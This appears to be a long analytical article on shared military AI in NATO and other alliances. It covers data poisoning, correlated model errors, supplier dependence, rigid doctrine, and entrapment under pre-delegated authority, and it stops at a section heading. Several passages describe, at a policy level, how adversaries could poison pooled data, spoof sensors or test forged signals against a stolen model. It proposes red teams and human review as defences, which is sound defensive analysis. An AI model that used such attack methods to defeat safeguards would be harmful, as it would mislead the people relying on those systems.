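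Lin-Greenberg argues that alliances are especially vulnerable because their systems draw on data from several countries, so one member's flawed data can affect operations across the alliance. Members also protect their networks to different standards, and a rival will look for the least protected one.

Better AI may make such attacks more attractive. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They argue that when machines make prediction easy, good data and human judgment about what matters become more valuable, so an enemy has more reason to attack both. It can poison the data or change the problem by using tactics absent from the training data.

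An enemy can also exploit the rules for human judgment. Suppose allies agree that a second officer must approve any strike likely to kill many civilians. An enemy that knew this could park its launchers beside blocks of flats to slow the allies down or start a quarrel among them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rivals to present targets that are morally harder to strike, and to attack the cohesion of alliances directly. They therefore doubt that AI will necessarily make wars faster, and think it could make them longer and less decisive. They argue from incentives and don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

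A rival can also attack judgment by forging orders. According to Lin-Greenberg, criminals in 2019 cloned the voice of a British energy executive and tricked an employee into transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rival could imitate an allied commander in the same way. Officers who have rarely worked with an ally may not know how its real orders arrive, which makes them easier to fool. A shared procedure would help, such as requiring officers to call back on a known line before they act on an unusual order.

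The experts whom Kunertova consulted for the NATO study thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, flooding algorithms with misleading data that fits no pattern, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. These are informed opinions rather than counts of real attacks, but they suggest that allies who protect only their data would leave a larger weakness, their people, exposed.

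### One corrupted source, 32 allies

NATO has 32 members. If each has an independent 2% chance of holding corrupted data, the chance that at least one does is about 48% (1 − 0.98³²). The consequences depend on whether the allies use 32 separate systems or a single pool of data. The table compares the two, on the worst-case assumption that one corrupted contribution corrupts the whole pool.

| Chance of relying on corrupted data | Separate systems | One shared pool |
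|---|---|---|
| At least one ally | 48% | 48% |
| Any particular ally | 2% | 48% |
| Two or more allies | 13% | 48% |
| All 32 allies | Almost zero | 48% |

An adversary who corrupted a shared data pool would give every allied capital the same wrong picture, so nothing would seem amiss. The same problem arises when several allies appear to confirm a false alarm. If the allies kept separate systems, a corrupted picture in one capital would probably conflict with the pictures in the others, and someone might ask why.

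The worst case is too pessimistic for most data. A few false images from one country may make little difference among millions of real ones, although an attacker could concentrate on the few images that show a rare type of launcher. Pooling also provides more data, which usually makes software more accurate, and lets staff compare one ally's contribution with another's. If staff screened every contribution before it entered the pool, they would need to catch about 97% of the corrupted ones to bring each ally's risk back down to 2%.

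Even without an attacker, one ally's faulty system can kill another ally's forces. In March 2003 a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The inquiry found faults in the system's identification logic, its procedures and its equipment. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that the Tornado failure was confined to one battery, whereas an error in an AI model would recur everywhere the model runs. That contrast is too sharp, because identical equipment could already repeat a mistake without machine learning.

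### The least protected member

An attacker can choose where to break in, so the weakest ally's security matters more than the average. Suppose 31 allies each have a 1% chance of a break-in and one careless ally has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one break-in is about 41%. Halving the risk at all 31 careful allies would lower it to 32%, while cutting the careless ally's risk to 1% would lower it to 28%. Fixing the careless ally would help even more against an attacker that targeted it directly.

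The remedy in this case is more standardisation. Lin-Greenberg proposes alliance-wide protocols for data security and integrity, which members could write into NATO's standardisation agreements. Allies could meet a minimum standard with different defences. If all 32 used the same security software, a flaw in it could let an attacker into every network.

Allies may also hesitate to pool data because it reveals their own weaknesses. Raw radar or satellite data can show what a country's sensors can and cannot detect, so if allies pool it, a spy in one ministry could learn the blind spots of several armies. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a technique that lets an algorithm work on several countries' data without revealing it to the other countries. An alliance intelligence centre could receive a list of likely targets without seeing the images behind it. But hidden inputs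 are harder to inspect, so each ally would have to check its own data for poisoning before submitting it.

### Does using different models help?

Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture," after fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can make a group's decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each member alone. The harm can occur without an attack or any other shock.

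For example, suppose two allies each send an aircraft to where their software predicts a hostile submarine will be. If both use the same model, which is right 60% of the time, both aircraft go to the same place and have a 60% chance of finding the submarine. If they use two independent models that are each right 50% of the time, the chance that at least one aircraft finds it is 75%. Kleinberg and Raghavan were considering employers and lenders, who each choose their own applicants. Their result is most relevant to allies when trying several answers is useful, as in a search, and less relevant when the allies must all act on one answer.

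Experiments on civilian AI suggest that the risk from sharing depends on which component is shared. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether shared components cause the same people to receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, while sharing a base model gave mixed results that depended on how developers had adapted it. Allies therefore have reason to worry about common datasets even when each country builds its own software.

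Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so the best systems may also be the least independent.

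Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is c, that share is

e₁e₂ + c√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

If two models had error rates of 10% and 5%, both would accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlapped completely. Using one method of reading a model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models would accept a false claim 2.9% of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and 2.2% of the time at 0.26.

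In tests on 15 models, switching to a model from a different family had little effect on shared mistakes. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models judged written claims, not radar tracks, so the figures do not transfer directly to warning or targeting. But NATO's ability to run models from several companies in Maven is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Radar and satellites work differently, so comparing their data is likely to provide a more independent check than having a second language model read the same report.

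*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about individual cases. Allies could choose such models to add variety, provided they measure how often the models fail together and don't just count suppliers.

### Depending on one supplier

An alliance can lose part of a shared system without any enemy action. The American version of Maven, for example, lost Claude in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If several allies had built a common procedure around Claude, each would have had to replace it or keep using a model that its most powerful ally had banned. Their test results would not have applied to the replacement, and officers would have had to learn which of the new model's answers to doubt. A rival that followed the dispute in the news could have chosen that moment to test the alliance.

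NATO's version of Maven can switch models, which limits this risk, but it still depends on Palantir for the platform. Kunertova recommends that allies examine their dependence on particular technologies, form a trusted group of suppliers and practise using backup systems for passing information. A procedure that officers can carry out with radios and paper maps would be slower, but a supplier could not withdraw it.

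### Keeping the rule private

Allies can agree on a rule without publishing it. Kunertova recommends that NATO decide what would trigger a response, warn that interference with its decision-support systems could have serious consequences, and keep the precise thresholds secret.

Secrecy can combine the advantages of a clear rule and a vague one. Suppose the allies always respond from level 5 upwards, so their officers know exactly what to do, but the rival knows only that a limit exists and thinks each whole number from 1 to 10 is equally likely. To the rival, the chance that an act at level x brings a response is x/10, just as under the vague rule, so a sudden provocation stops being worthwhile at level 2.

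A patient rival can gradually remove this advantage by escalating one level at a time. If a level-1 act goes unanswered, nine possible limits remain, and the chance that level 2 brings a response is only one in nine. If level 2 also goes unanswered, the chance at level 3 is one in eight. Considering each step on its own, the rival benefits from continuing until level 6, where the chance reaches one in five. With the true limit at 5, the rival would get away with four provocations before the allies responded. Their response would reveal the limit to the rival and anyone watching.

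The allies could move the limit from time to time, but they could also stop ignoring small provocations. The rule in the example is weak mainly because nothing happens below 5. The allies could openly promise to stop every minor intrusion and impose a small penalty, so that the rival would gain nothing and lose 2 each time. Such a promise is also easier to believe than a threat of war over a drone. It would not work against acts that the allies can't detect or can't blame on anyone in time.

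### Procedures that survive disclosure

Any rule that 32 governments know may leak. Code designers have long planned for such leaks. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, as long as the key remains secret.

Some AI procedures could meet that standard. Suppose allies treat a missile warning as confirmed only if a satellite and a radar both detect the launch. An enemy that knows the rule still has to fool both sensors. If it had an independent 10% chance of fooling each one, it would have a 1% chance of fooling both. By contrast, suppose the allies accept a warning whenever one particular model gives it a confidence score above 0.9. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model could privately test forged signals until one passed.

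Allies could therefore let a rival learn that they require two sensors and a human check, while hiding the sensors' positions, the model and its settings. They could test whether a procedure still works once a rival knows it by giving all of it to a team of their own experts and asking them to defeat it. A Small Wars Journal article recommends that such teams try spoofing and data poisoning, and that they have the authority to block a system that fails. It also recommends recording where all training data came from and giving commanders clear authority to switch off a model that behaves erratically.

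A government can't change its threshold for using force as quickly as it can change a cipher key, because the threshold reflects what its voters and allies will accept. If a rival learns that an alliance is unwilling to fight over a small island, a new procedure will not hide that unwillingness.

### Where national rules differ

Without a common rule, allies still have their own national rules. The differences between those rules, a concern raised in Global Security Review, can show a rival where the alliance hesitates.

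NATO's air defences are a current example, though it concerns rules on the use of force, not AI. Drone incursions into NATO airspace rose steadily over the 18 months to September 2026, according to RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*. Most of the drones were Russian, but some were stray Ukrainian ones. Members decide how and where NATO may use their weapons, and some allies complain that the resulting patchwork of rules stops the alliance's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, from dealing with threats quickly. Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, described a plan to let Grynkewich move weapons around the alliance and set their readiness without formal approval.

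Russia could learn of the problem from public reporting. The next morning, the Russian military broadcaster Звезда carried the same story in a report titled *Politico* (2026), including the fact that each country controls the use of its own weapons. Altman (2026) reported in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that NATO had begun implementing new air-defence plans by September.

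Allies continued to disagree just as publicly. Three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November 2026. Poland wanted allies to shoot down Russian drones and missiles while they were still over Ukraine, but members could not agree, according to Novinky's *NATO se neshoduje na sestřelování ruských dronů nad Ukrajinou* (2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said so at a press conference, B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reports.

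These events show that a rival can learn where an alliance hesitates even when each member sets its own rules, but they don't establish that differences between those rules caused the incursions. Some of the drones had strayed off course, and Russia might have sent the others whatever the rules were. NATO aircraft also shot down several drones, over Poland in 2025 and over Estonia and Latvia in 2026, so a rival could not count on getting through.

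Not every common rule would be an improvement. Suppose one ally responds to acts at level 3 or above and another only at level 7 or above. A rival can go as far as level 6 against the second ally without a response. If both adopt level 5 as their threshold, the second ally will respond earlier, but the first will no longer respond to acts at levels 3 and 4. The allies could instead agree that everyone will respond by level 5 and that any member may respond sooner. This would lower the second ally's threshold without raising the first's, although the second might then be drawn into a fight that began over an act it would have ignored.

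## Do standard procedures make doctrine rigid?

Doctrine is the set of principles that guides how a military force fights. NATO defines it as authoritative but requiring judgement in its application. A standardised procedure leaves less to judgement, because it fixes who does what and in which order. If allies build such procedures into software, officers may follow the steps even when they no longer suit the situation. A rival that noticed this could create a situation the procedure was not designed for, and so lower r, the chance of a response. In a crisis, the only option ready for use might also be more violent than a leader wants.

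Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. A platoon told to keep a bridge open can decide which bank to defend. West, Keene and colleagues point out in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army journal article, that this freedom does not extend to altering equipment. If the platoon's drone can't recognise a new kind of camouflage, mission command doesn't authorise the soldiers to change the drone's software.

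Most of the evidence on this question covers one country's forces at a time. It is about AI decision support and military routines in general, and applies only indirectly to procedures that allies share.

### How software can narrow a commander's choice

COA-GPT is an experimental planning system from the US Army's research laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) explains that the system's language model receives the mission, maps and military doctrine, and proposes courses of action within seconds. A simulation then scores each plan, adding 10 points for destroying an enemy force or taking key terrain and subtracting 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats.

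Suppose a brigade faces a rival's troops across a disputed border. One plan destroys six enemy units and loses two, for a score of 40. Another pulls four units back to give diplomats time, and scores −40. If the government wants to avoid a war, the withdrawal may be the better plan, but an officer who looks only at the highest scores will not consider it. The commander can give COA-GPT feedback and ask for changes, but this helps only if someone notices that the scoring doesn't suit the situation. Gallitelli compares the scoring to the enemy body count that American forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and only 2% of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

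Training data can narrow the choice too, because it comes from past wars and exercises. West and colleagues describe US Marines who got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, which the system had never learned to recognise as human behaviour. In Ukraine in 2022, new Russian camouflage confused the software on Ukrainian drones, and volunteers retrained it within days. An alliance that allowed only approved versions of a model would have to approve the retrained one just as fast. West and colleagues suggest 24 to 48 hours as a useful target, but they warn that if each unit fixes its own software, forces may end up with incompatible versions.

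Approval steps that nobody can skip cause another kind of rigidity. Suppose a strike needs five officials to approve it on screen, and each is reachable 95% of the time. If their absences are independent, all five are reachable only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). On paper, a deputy could sign instead, but the software may not accept a deputy. If it accepted one equally reachable deputy for each official, all five approvals could be obtained about 99% of the time, with no checks removed.

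Changing a shared rule is slower still. NATO decides by consensus, so all 32 member governments must accept a new alliance-wide rule. If each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing at each monthly meeting, all 32 would agree only 19% of the time, and the change would take about five months on average. Real governments influence one another, so agreement could come sooner, or one determined opponent could block it for years.

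### Allison and the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known argument that routines constrain leaders comes from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Allison argued that governments act largely through organisations, and that organisations do what they have already practised. Although the Soviet deployment in Cuba depended on secrecy, the crews followed standard procedure. They laid out their missile sites much as they did at home and did little to camouflage them, so American analysts recognised the sites in aerial photographs.

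In Allison's account, routine also shaped the American options. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered a much larger attack, adapted from an existing plan, that would also hit airfields and other military targets. The Air Force classed the missiles as mobile, which suggested they might be gone before the bombers arrived, although moving them would have taken days. This made the surgical strike look less practical than it was and strengthened the case for a naval blockade. A shared AI database could mislead allies in the same way if it used one label for launchers that can leave in minutes and launchers that need a week.

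Later scholars challenged this account. Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents choose their officials and can overrule them, so blaming routines excuses leaders for their own decisions. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that routines also let an organisation do things it could not otherwise do. White House recordings also weaken the air-strike example. They show that the military chiefs opposed a limited strike partly because it would leave Cuban aircraft and air defences able to hit back, so their large plan reflected military judgement as well as habit. Allison used the recordings when he revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999.

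The case still supports the narrower claim that leaders start from the options their organisations have prepared. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing the blockade, and his advisers used that time to question what the Air Force had offered. A president with 12 minutes to answer a missile warning would probably have to choose from the prepared options.

### Lindsay on institutions and automation

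Routines work best on problems that recur in the same form. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that laws, technical standards and shared protocols make commercial life regular enough to give AI plentiful data and settled goals. War is much less regular, because enemies try to surprise each other and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay concludes that automation succeeds where institutions have already made a task regular.

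To support the argument, Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning.

| Condition | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | Rarely true, because so many factors interact |
| Many recorded examples exist | Exercises supply some, but every war is different |
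| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals shift, and people dispute them |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions depend on it |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders must justify their decisions |
| Some error is acceptable | Often, but less so in nuclear operations |
| The task changes slowly | Both sides keep changing their methods |
| No physical skill is needed | War is physically demanding |

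Advances in AI since 2023 have weakened some of these objections, because language models can now follow long chains of reasoning and draw on broad background knowledge. But better models do not provide records of a war that has not happened or determine what a government wants from one. Lindsay also points out that if AI speeds up war, the AI's task will change faster, which would make the AI harder to rely on.

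By this reasoning, allies can safely standardise supply requests and much routine intelligence work, but should be more careful about standardising responses to an enemy's unexpected move. Lindsay also expects armed forces that adopt AI to make their own work more regular so that the software can function. This could make doctrine rigid without anyone intending it. If planners learn that the software handles a frontal attack well and a feint badly, they may gradually stop proposing feints.

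Soldiers and engineers have usually corrected such problems as they went along. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas noted that programmers used to fly to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software, and that military software became reliable only through such repairs. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to make them.

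### Fitting AI to command

*From Reliability to Fit*, a recent military article, considers how a staff can use AI and still be able to change its mind. It separates puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Counting the tanks near a border is a puzzle. Whether the rival means to invade or only to bargain is closer to a mystery, because the rival may not have decided. Fixed roles and sequences help a staff turn information into orders, but they are less effective at getting it to ask whether it has understood the situation or is pursuing the right goal. The article proposes that commanders keep checking whether the combined work of people and software still fits events, and treat uncertainty as a reason to revise their view.

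Officers can be more rigid than the software. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to propose plans so unusual that commanders reject them. They compare such plans to General Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. His subordinate Sherman predicted that it would fail, but Grant cut loose from his supply lines and took the city.

Hill and Blair suggest having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, much as artillery crews compare separate calculations before firing. A commander would have reason to trust a plan the systems agreed on, and a person would step in when they disagreed. This works well for firing data, which has a correct answer, but in campaign planning it could favour conventional plans. If three systems each had an independent 20% chance of proposing an unusual but excellent plan, all three would propose it only 0.8% of the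 time. Commanders would need time to study the disagreements closely to find it.

### When standards make forces more flexible

Standard routines can also free people to improvise. Lindsay notes that even Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who stressed war's uncertainty, valued routine because practice makes leadership quick and reliable. Gallitelli observes that a commander's staff usually has time to evaluate only two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens. Plans based on one doctrine and ranked by one score may still resemble each other, so the staff gains most if it can also change the scoring.

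Common parts make it easier to regroup forces. If 32 allies each used a different data format, they would need 496 translators to connect every pair (32 × 31 ÷ 2). With a common format, each ally needs only one translator. Standardized hardware can help too. In a NATO exercise that West and colleagues describe, jamming disabled the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles. Technicians were able to fit different radios and an optical link overnight because the vehicles accepted interchangeable modules.

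Allies can also write flexibility into the rule. NATO members may ratify a standardisation agreement with reservations, so one government's objection doesn't have to stop the others. Software can enforce such exceptions, as Maven does with images marked "not for targeting". However, planners must then keep track of more differences.

An expiry date stops an outdated rule from surviving only because governments can't agree on a replacement. But if renewal requires consensus, one government can end a useful rule by refusing, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Allies could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance that a rule due to expire during an emergency continues for another 90 days.

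A manual fallback is useful only if staff have practised it. *From Reliability to Fit* warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need without it. Allies could run the same exercise with the software on and off, then compare how long each decision took and how many errors officers caught. If the manual version took ten hours and the enemy was likely to act in three, the allies would know their fallback was still too slow.

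### Akashteer: a system without agreed rules

Having too few agreed rules can also cause problems. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before fully codifying the procedures for it, and gained a short-term advantage while doctrine fell behind. Kreps calls the network AI-powered, but the Indian government's description, in the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, does not mention AI. It describes an automated system that combines radar data into one picture and helps direct guns and missiles.

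The Indian army began introducing the Akashteer network in April 2024 (The Week, *Army starts induction of Akashteer system to enhance air defence posture*, 2024). By January 2025, four months before India and Pakistan fought, the army had received 107 of the 455 units it needed and had linked Akashteer to the air force's network at only one site (ThePrint, *How IAF, Army are moving towards jointness*).

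The defences appear to have worked well. In *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, Peri (2025) says that the army and air force networks worked in sync against waves of Pakistani drones, which at one point numbered more than 600. The government claims that Akashteer stopped every incoming projectile, but Peri says only that army air defences brought down most of the small drones.

Kreps's account of the missing procedures also needs qualifying. In *Control of Air Littoral by Land Forces*, Singh says that India already had detailed joint procedures for the airspace above a battlefield, but that the army had not ratified them. Singh is an air force officer and wants the air force to keep control of that airspace. In *Stop Fighting Over Airspace*, Banerjee (2025) replies that the 2025 fighting required improvised procedures, and that ground units often wait several minutes before they can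 fire at drones. Banerjee cites no source for this claim about delays.

Both sides of the dispute accept that aircraft and ground weapons did not operate freely in the same airspace. Singh explains that the large number of drones forced commanders to prioritize ground weapons in most situations, while fighters flew mainly offensive missions. Keeping aircraft away from the guns is a sensible improvisation, but it gives up some of the benefits a common network should bring. Neither writer shows that the lack of an agreed rule caused a defeat or an accident.

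India released a joint air-defence doctrine on 29 May 2026, more than two years after the army began introducing Akashteer. Telangana Today's *CDS Gen Chauhan releases doctrine on joint air defence* (2026) reported that the doctrine was meant to integrate the three services more closely. But in August, Business Standard's *One sky, one command* (2026) still argued against army control of the airspace above the battlefield. If two services under one government take this long to agree, 32 governments could take longer.

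Central control can provide flexibility. India's air chief, A. P. Singh, said that centrally allocating scarce equipment and quickly reallocating it had proved decisive in 2025, according to The Hitavada's *IAF fully committed to jointness, integration* (2026). His own service would do much of the allocating, but he also warned against planning for a future battlefield with "excessive certainty".

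Pakistan may see the new doctrine differently. *Indian Joint Air Defence Doctrine*, a paper from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that better-coordinated defences could convince Indian leaders that they are safe from retaliation and make them more willing to attack. On that view, standardising the procedure could make the next crisis less stable even as it makes India's forces more effective.

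### Which layers limit flexibility?

Common data formats limit flexibility least. A standard way to report a radar track doesn't determine how anyone responds to it, and it lets a commander bring in another ally's radar at short notice. But the format needs a field for uncertainty, or an officer's "possibly a launcher" may reach headquarters as "launcher".

Shared software is more restrictive when its users can't change the options it offers, how it scores them or the model it uses. How much a staff procedure restricts officers depends on what it fixes. A rule that officers must check which sensor produced a warning leaves them free to draw their own conclusions, whereas a rule that they must choose one of the software's top three plans does not.

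Authority rules are likely to be the most rigid, because governments must agree to change them. Kreps reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to AI output, and proposes a common standard. High confidence could permit immediate action, medium confidence would require human review and low confidence would require more data. If an enemy found a way to make the software report high confidence in wrong answers, forces could act on those answers without review until someone changed or suspended the rule. Commanders would therefore need authority to require human review without waiting for the allies to agree. But a government may want removing a check to be slow and difficult, especially where nuclear weapons are involved.

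## Do shared procedures help allies act together?

In a crisis, each ally fears that its partners won't help if it is attacked, and also that a partner will start a fight and pull the others in. A shared procedure can ease both fears by settling in advance who will do what, but it can also commit every member to a response that only one of them wanted.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Scholars call the first fear abandonment and the second entrapment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credits both concepts to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum and explains why easing one fear tends to worsen the other. Firm backing reassures an ally but may lead it to take more risks. If a state keeps its promise vague, it can restrain the ally more easily, but both the ally and the enemy may doubt the promise.

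Suppose that under a vague promise an ally has a 4% chance each year of being attacked and a 1% chance of starting a war. A firm promise cuts the risk of attack to 1%. If the emboldened ally's chance of starting a war rises to 3%, the total risk of war still falls, from about 5% to 4%. If that chance rises to 5% instead, the total risk increases to about 6%.

In 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, faced this dilemma with France and Russia on one side and Germany on the other. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but the warning came too late to affect German decisions. Snyder notes that historians disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have averted the war.

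A detailed common procedure for AI works like a firm promise. An exposed ally knows what help to expect, and a cautious partner is less able to restrain that ally by being vague about its support.

### Acting before the others can confer

Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI will leave allies less time for the bargaining that alliance decisions require. The article describes an American exercise in which a satellite detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent an aircraft to take a closer look. Software then chose the best weapon and passed the target's position to a nearby destroyer. If the satellite, the aircraft and the destroyer had belonged to three different allies, the software could have completed these steps before their governments had discussed whether to fire.

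Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing in Global Security Review, warns of "entrapment at machine speed", in which an ally's autonomous system opens fire and the United States faces the consequences of an escalation decision it never made. Software that only gives advice can have a similar effect if a government mobilises on its recommendation before partners have seen the data.

The same speed can increase the fear of abandonment. If a front-line state's software reports an attack and a distant partner wants an hour to check, the front-line state may feel deserted. It might let its own systems act without waiting, which would make the partner more afraid of entrapment. An enemy could make both fears worse with forged videos. Lin-Greenberg suggests that a fake clip of a leader questioning the alliance could slow decisions while governments worked out what their partners intended.

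NATO members disagreed in 2025 about how to respond after Russian aircraft and drones entered Polish and Estonian airspace, though the dispute didn't involve AI. Some wanted to shoot down intruding jets, while others warned about getting dragged into a conflict, according to SpaceWar. One NATO diplomat called it "a bit of an artificial debate", since the alliance was ready to shoot at any direct threat. But Poland said it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission, Defense One (2025) reported.

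Consultation is slow partly because everyone waits for the last government to answer. Suppose 32 governments take an average of two hours to answer an urgent question, with independent delays that follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times. The first 24 answers would arrive within about 2.7 hours on average, but the last would take about 8. Software that speeds up the fastest governments would barely shorten the wait.

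Article 5 leaves each NATO member free to decide how to respond, so willing members do not have to wait for the others. But if they act first, the others may find themselves at war before they have decided how to respond.

### NATO's lost days in the 1970s

NATO has lost decision time before. Lin-Greenberg, drawing on a 1991 study by Paul Stares, reports that until 1978 analysts thought the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies needed 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe. That gave NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. As the Pact modernised its forces, the estimate fell to 14 days, and the time for deliberation fell to four days.

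The alliance responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time for political approval. It also streamlined its communications and consultation procedures and held more exercises in raising alerts and mobilising troops.

Even the 14-day figure applied only to the largest attack. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978), a secret estimate prepared jointly by American intelligence agencies, also covered smaller, quicker attacks. It measured their size in fronts, large wartime formations of many divisions each.

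| Attacking force | Preparation needed | Warning for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Two fronts, about 40 divisions | About 4 days | 3 days or more |
| Three fronts, 50 to 60 divisions | About 8 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts, about 90 divisions | About 14 days | About 12 days |

If the alliance deliberated for four days, the smallest of these attacks could begin before it had finished. The agencies thought such an attack extremely unlikely except in very urgent circumstances, but they disagreed about what those circumstances were. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought only an imminent NATO attack would make Moscow rush. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the armed services' intelligence branches thought Moscow might also rush to pre-empt NATO's *defensive* preparations if it believed truly vital interests were at stake.

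If the second group was right, a commander who used the new authority to raise an alert might have provoked the attack the alert was meant to deter. Faster decisions made NATO harder to surprise, but also more likely to take a step that Moscow could misread.

The precedent is good evidence that allies can adapt their procedures when they lose time, but it does not establish that the changes deterred anyone. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because ministers still had time to meet when NATO went from seven days to four, while an AI-supported strike may leave only minutes.

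### Who may fire without asking?

Ballistic missile defence is a closer parallel. Missiles fired at Europe would arrive before governments could confer, so NATO considered authorising lower-level commanders in advance to launch interceptors under agreed rules. In 2010 a group of experts advising the alliance recommended delegating authority this way for responding to missile and cyber attacks.

Governments can accept this more easily for interceptors than for most weapons. An interceptor fired at a real missile destroys the missile and harms nobody in the country that launched it. A mistaken launch can still kill people, as happened when Patriot crews fired in error in Iraq, but it is less likely to start a war than a mistaken strike on an enemy's territory.

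NATO recently extended pre-delegation in the air. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that allies agreed at the Ankara summit in July 2026 to change the mission that has patrolled Baltic skies since 2004. NATO's top commander in Europe now holds the authority to engage a target and delegates it to the pilot through an operations centre in Germany. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said there were "no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

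An Estonian radar operator can now expect an allied pilot to act without first seeking approval from a distant capital, which should ease the fear of abandonment. But the pilot depends on the track shown in the cockpit. If AI labelled that track wrongly, delegation would leave fewer people to catch the error before a missile is fired.

Lin-Greenberg warns that under pre-delegation, junior commanders may use force in ways that political leaders did not want, and rivals get more chances to deceive someone with the authority to act. If a forged order or false track had a 1% chance of fooling any one commander into firing, an enemy who tried to deceive ten commanders with that authority would have a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one to fire (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

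Allies can limit both problems by delegating some decisions and reserving others for senior commanders. DroneXL (2026) quotes General Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, as saying that shooting down an unmanned drone is "a much easier decision". A rule could let a pilot destroy a drone at once but require a higher commander's approval to shoot down a crewed aircraft, since killing a Russian pilot is far more likely to bring retaliation. Defense One describes a similar practice already in use, in which the decision may rest with the pilot or go as high as NATO's top commander, depending on the threat.

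### The network and the caveats in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan included personnel from more than three dozen countries. At first their computer networks could not exchange information, so they had no common picture for surveillance or artillery strikes. NATO planners drafted agreements on sharing intelligence and built the Afghan Mission Network, which let headquarters and troops in the field exchange information. It worked well enough that NATO based a permanent successor on it.

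Lin-Greenberg takes this as evidence that written agreements and technical fixes together can remove barriers between allies. The case supports that claim for sharing information, but the network left other barriers in place during the same war. Governments kept dozens of national caveats, which restricted where their troops could go and what they could do, so two officers looking at the same map could have different permission to act on it. Defence officials complained, according to DroneXL, that the caveats made command "unnecessarily complicated".

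NATO members still place different national limits, known as caveats, on how their air defences can be used. One country may let its pilots shoot down an object based on radar readings, while another requires them to see it first (Euronews, 2025). A shared AI system that identified drones from radar would speed up the first country's response but do little to speed up the second's. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, wants "greater clarity" about such limits, according to RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025).

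The practical damage from national caveats is harder to establish. NATO officials told Euronews that caveats had caused no problem in September 2025, when nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace. Grynkewich recalled in DefenseScoop (2026) that Dutch jets under NATO command shot down several of the drones. Differences in national rules may therefore matter less when the threat is obvious and the targets are uncrewed. They would probably matter more if a target had a crew or if an AI system's identification were in doubt.

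### The US-Japan guidelines of 2024

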